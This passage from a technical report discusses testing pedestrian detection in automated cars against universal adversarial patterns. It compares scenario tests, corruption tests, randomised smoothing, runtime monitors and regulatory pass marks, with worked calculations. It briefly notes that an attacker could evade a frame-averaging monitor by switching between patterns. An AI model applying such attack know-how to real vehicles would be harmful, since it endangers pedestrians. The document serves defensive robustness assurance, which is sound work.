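| Evidence from clean frames | On a further set of 240 pedestrians in front of scaffolding or railings, version 4.2 missed 47 and version 4.5 missed 27 |
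| Assumptions | The frames represent the streets where the car will drive; the test software processes images as the production camera does; the search was strong enough, as a search without gradients did no more damage |
| Remaining doubt | A better search may find a worse pattern; image-specific perturbations of the same size still hide 288 of 300 pedestrians; the test covers neither night nor rain |
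| Follow-up | In video, two of the seven lost pedestrians stayed hidden until the car was within 20 metres; the engineers add both scenes to the simulation tests |
| Validity | Until the next change to the network, the camera or the image processing |

The clean frames with scaffolding are probably the most valuable evidence in the table, because they show fewer errors in a situation that the car will meet, whereas the result of 7 of 300 concerns a pattern that it probably won't. The claim doesn't mention attackers because the result of 288 of 300 under image-specific perturbations would contradict any general claim of resistance to attack. The manufacturer needs a separate argument about attackers, for instance that the camera signs its images so that the car's computer can reject altered ones.

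### When to repeat the test

The test should be repeated whenever the network gets new weights, and also after less visible changes such as compression. Yan and Yin point out that driving networks run on special chips, not on the graphics cards researchers use, and that compressing networks for these chips raises further robustness questions. When a supplier converts a network to lower numerical precision, its decision boundaries may shift slightly. The tester should compute patterns on the original version, where gradients are reliable, and then measure their effect on the converted one.

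A different lens, resolution or noise filter can also change the result, even if the network stays the same. A shift of two pixels can make a standard pattern ineffective, so an old pattern may seem harmless on a new camera only because it is misaligned.

Old patterns are still useful as a quick first check, because if one of them breaks the new version, the tester needn't compute anything.

Under UN Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer has to report every modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance to the authority, which may then require a further assessment. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 UN regulations, including Nos. 155 and 157. These provisions would make it easier to tell which version of a network a test result belongs to.

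### What other tests add

The fragment leaves gaps that more universal patterns wouldn't close.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation test | Finds a weakness shared by many frames without anyone having to guess its cause | How often the weakness matters in traffic |
| Scenario tests | Show how the whole vehicle behaves in dangerous situations | Situations that nobody thought of |
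| Corruption tests | Measure performance under blur, noise, rain or fog of a stated strength | Disturbances outside the chosen list |
| Formal verification | Proves a limit for every perturbation within a budget | Large networks, and anything outside the budget |
| Runtime monitoring | Can detect problems after release | Attacks designed to avoid detection, and delays and false alarms |

Scenario tests and corruption tests relate directly to conditions on the road, so they should be the main evidence about ordinary driving. The car must handle a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. But people choose the scenarios and corruptions, and they tend to choose problems they already know. In the example, nobody had thought of scaffolding until they saw the computed pattern.

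Bär and colleagues, four of whom worked at Volkswagen, call for methods to certify perception networks. For large networks, where exact verification is too expensive, the accepted option according to Yan and Yin is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p<sub>A</sub>* a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class and *p<sub>B</sub>* an upper bound on the probability of any other. The answer then can't change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

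$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee is probabilistic in practice, because the tester estimates both probabilities by sampling.

This guarantee is far too small for universal perturbations of a street image, even under generous assumptions. If the noise has a strength of 64 grey levels, a quarter of the scale, and the network still gives the right answer 99% of the time, *R* is about 149. A pattern that changes every value in a half-resolution Cityscapes frame by a single grey level has a length of 1,254. The guarantee would therefore cover such a pattern only up to about 0.12 grey levels per value.

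Runtime monitors check the input or the network's behaviour while the car drives. Yan and Yin consider it an open question whether detecting adversarial examples is worthwhile in automated driving. Some detectors protect online services by rejecting long series of nearly identical queries, but a car's camera produces such series all the time. False alarms are another obstacle, since a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise 72 of them an hour at 20 frames per second.

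A monitor could detect a universal pattern because the pattern stays the same while the scene changes. It could remove the main image content from each frame and average what remains. If the remainder varies independently by about five grey levels from frame to frame, the average over 100 frames would vary by only 0.5, and a fixed pattern of five grey levels would stand out. However, collecting 100 frames takes five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. The monitor could therefore reveal tampering but might do so too late to prevent a collision with a pedestrian, and an attacker could evade it by switching between several patterns.

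### Whether there should be a pass mark

The hardest choice in the procedure is the 5%, because no calculation produces it. One might try to derive it from an accepted accident rate. Let *A* be the tolerated number of collisions per hour, *E* the number of relevant pedestrians per hour, *q* the share of driving time in which the pattern is present, and *c* the chance that a lost pedestrian leads to a collision. The highest acceptable share of lost pedestrians is then

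$$L=\frac{A}{E\,q\,c}$$

If there is one relevant pedestrian per hour, the tolerated rate is one collision in ten million hours, and *c* is 10%, then *L* is 10<sup>−6</sup>/*q*. If attackers were active during one hour in 10,000, *L* would be 1%. At one hour in 100,000 it would be 10%, and at one in a million even a pattern that hides every pedestrian would be acceptable. Nobody knows *q* to within a factor of 100. Averaging over driving hours is also misleading for attacks, because one universal pattern could work on every car with the same network on the same day.

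There is nevertheless a good case for a pass mark. Without one, a manufacturer can explain away any result, for example by dismissing 104 lost pedestrians as the effect of an unrealistic pattern. Buyers need a number to put in supplier contracts. Regulators need one too, because when a manufacturer claims robustness as a security mitigation, someone has to decide what counts as effective. UNECE leaves such numbers to the approval authorities, which have to tell each other what minimum performance levels they apply. ISO/PAS 8800 includes the design of thresholds but leaves the safety argument to each project.

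One argument against a pass mark is that it rewards weak tests. Suppose each computed pattern has an independent 20% chance of exceeding the limit. The same network would then pass 80% of the time if the tester computes one pattern, but only 7% of the time if the tester computes 12. A pass mark also encourages developers to train for the test, for instance with shared adversarial training, which can leave a network vulnerable to image-specific perturbations.

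The case against a pass mark is stronger when the test is part of a SOTIF argument, because the limit has no link to risk in ordinary traffic. A limit can still be useful there if engineers must investigate when it is exceeded, and if staying below it counts as little evidence in the network's favour. The plan should fix the search effort along with the limit, including the methods, the number of patterns and the number of passes, so that nobody can meet the limit by searching less. A true pass mark makes sense in two narrower cases, when a new version must not be worse than the old one and when the manufacturer claims robustness as protection against a named attack.
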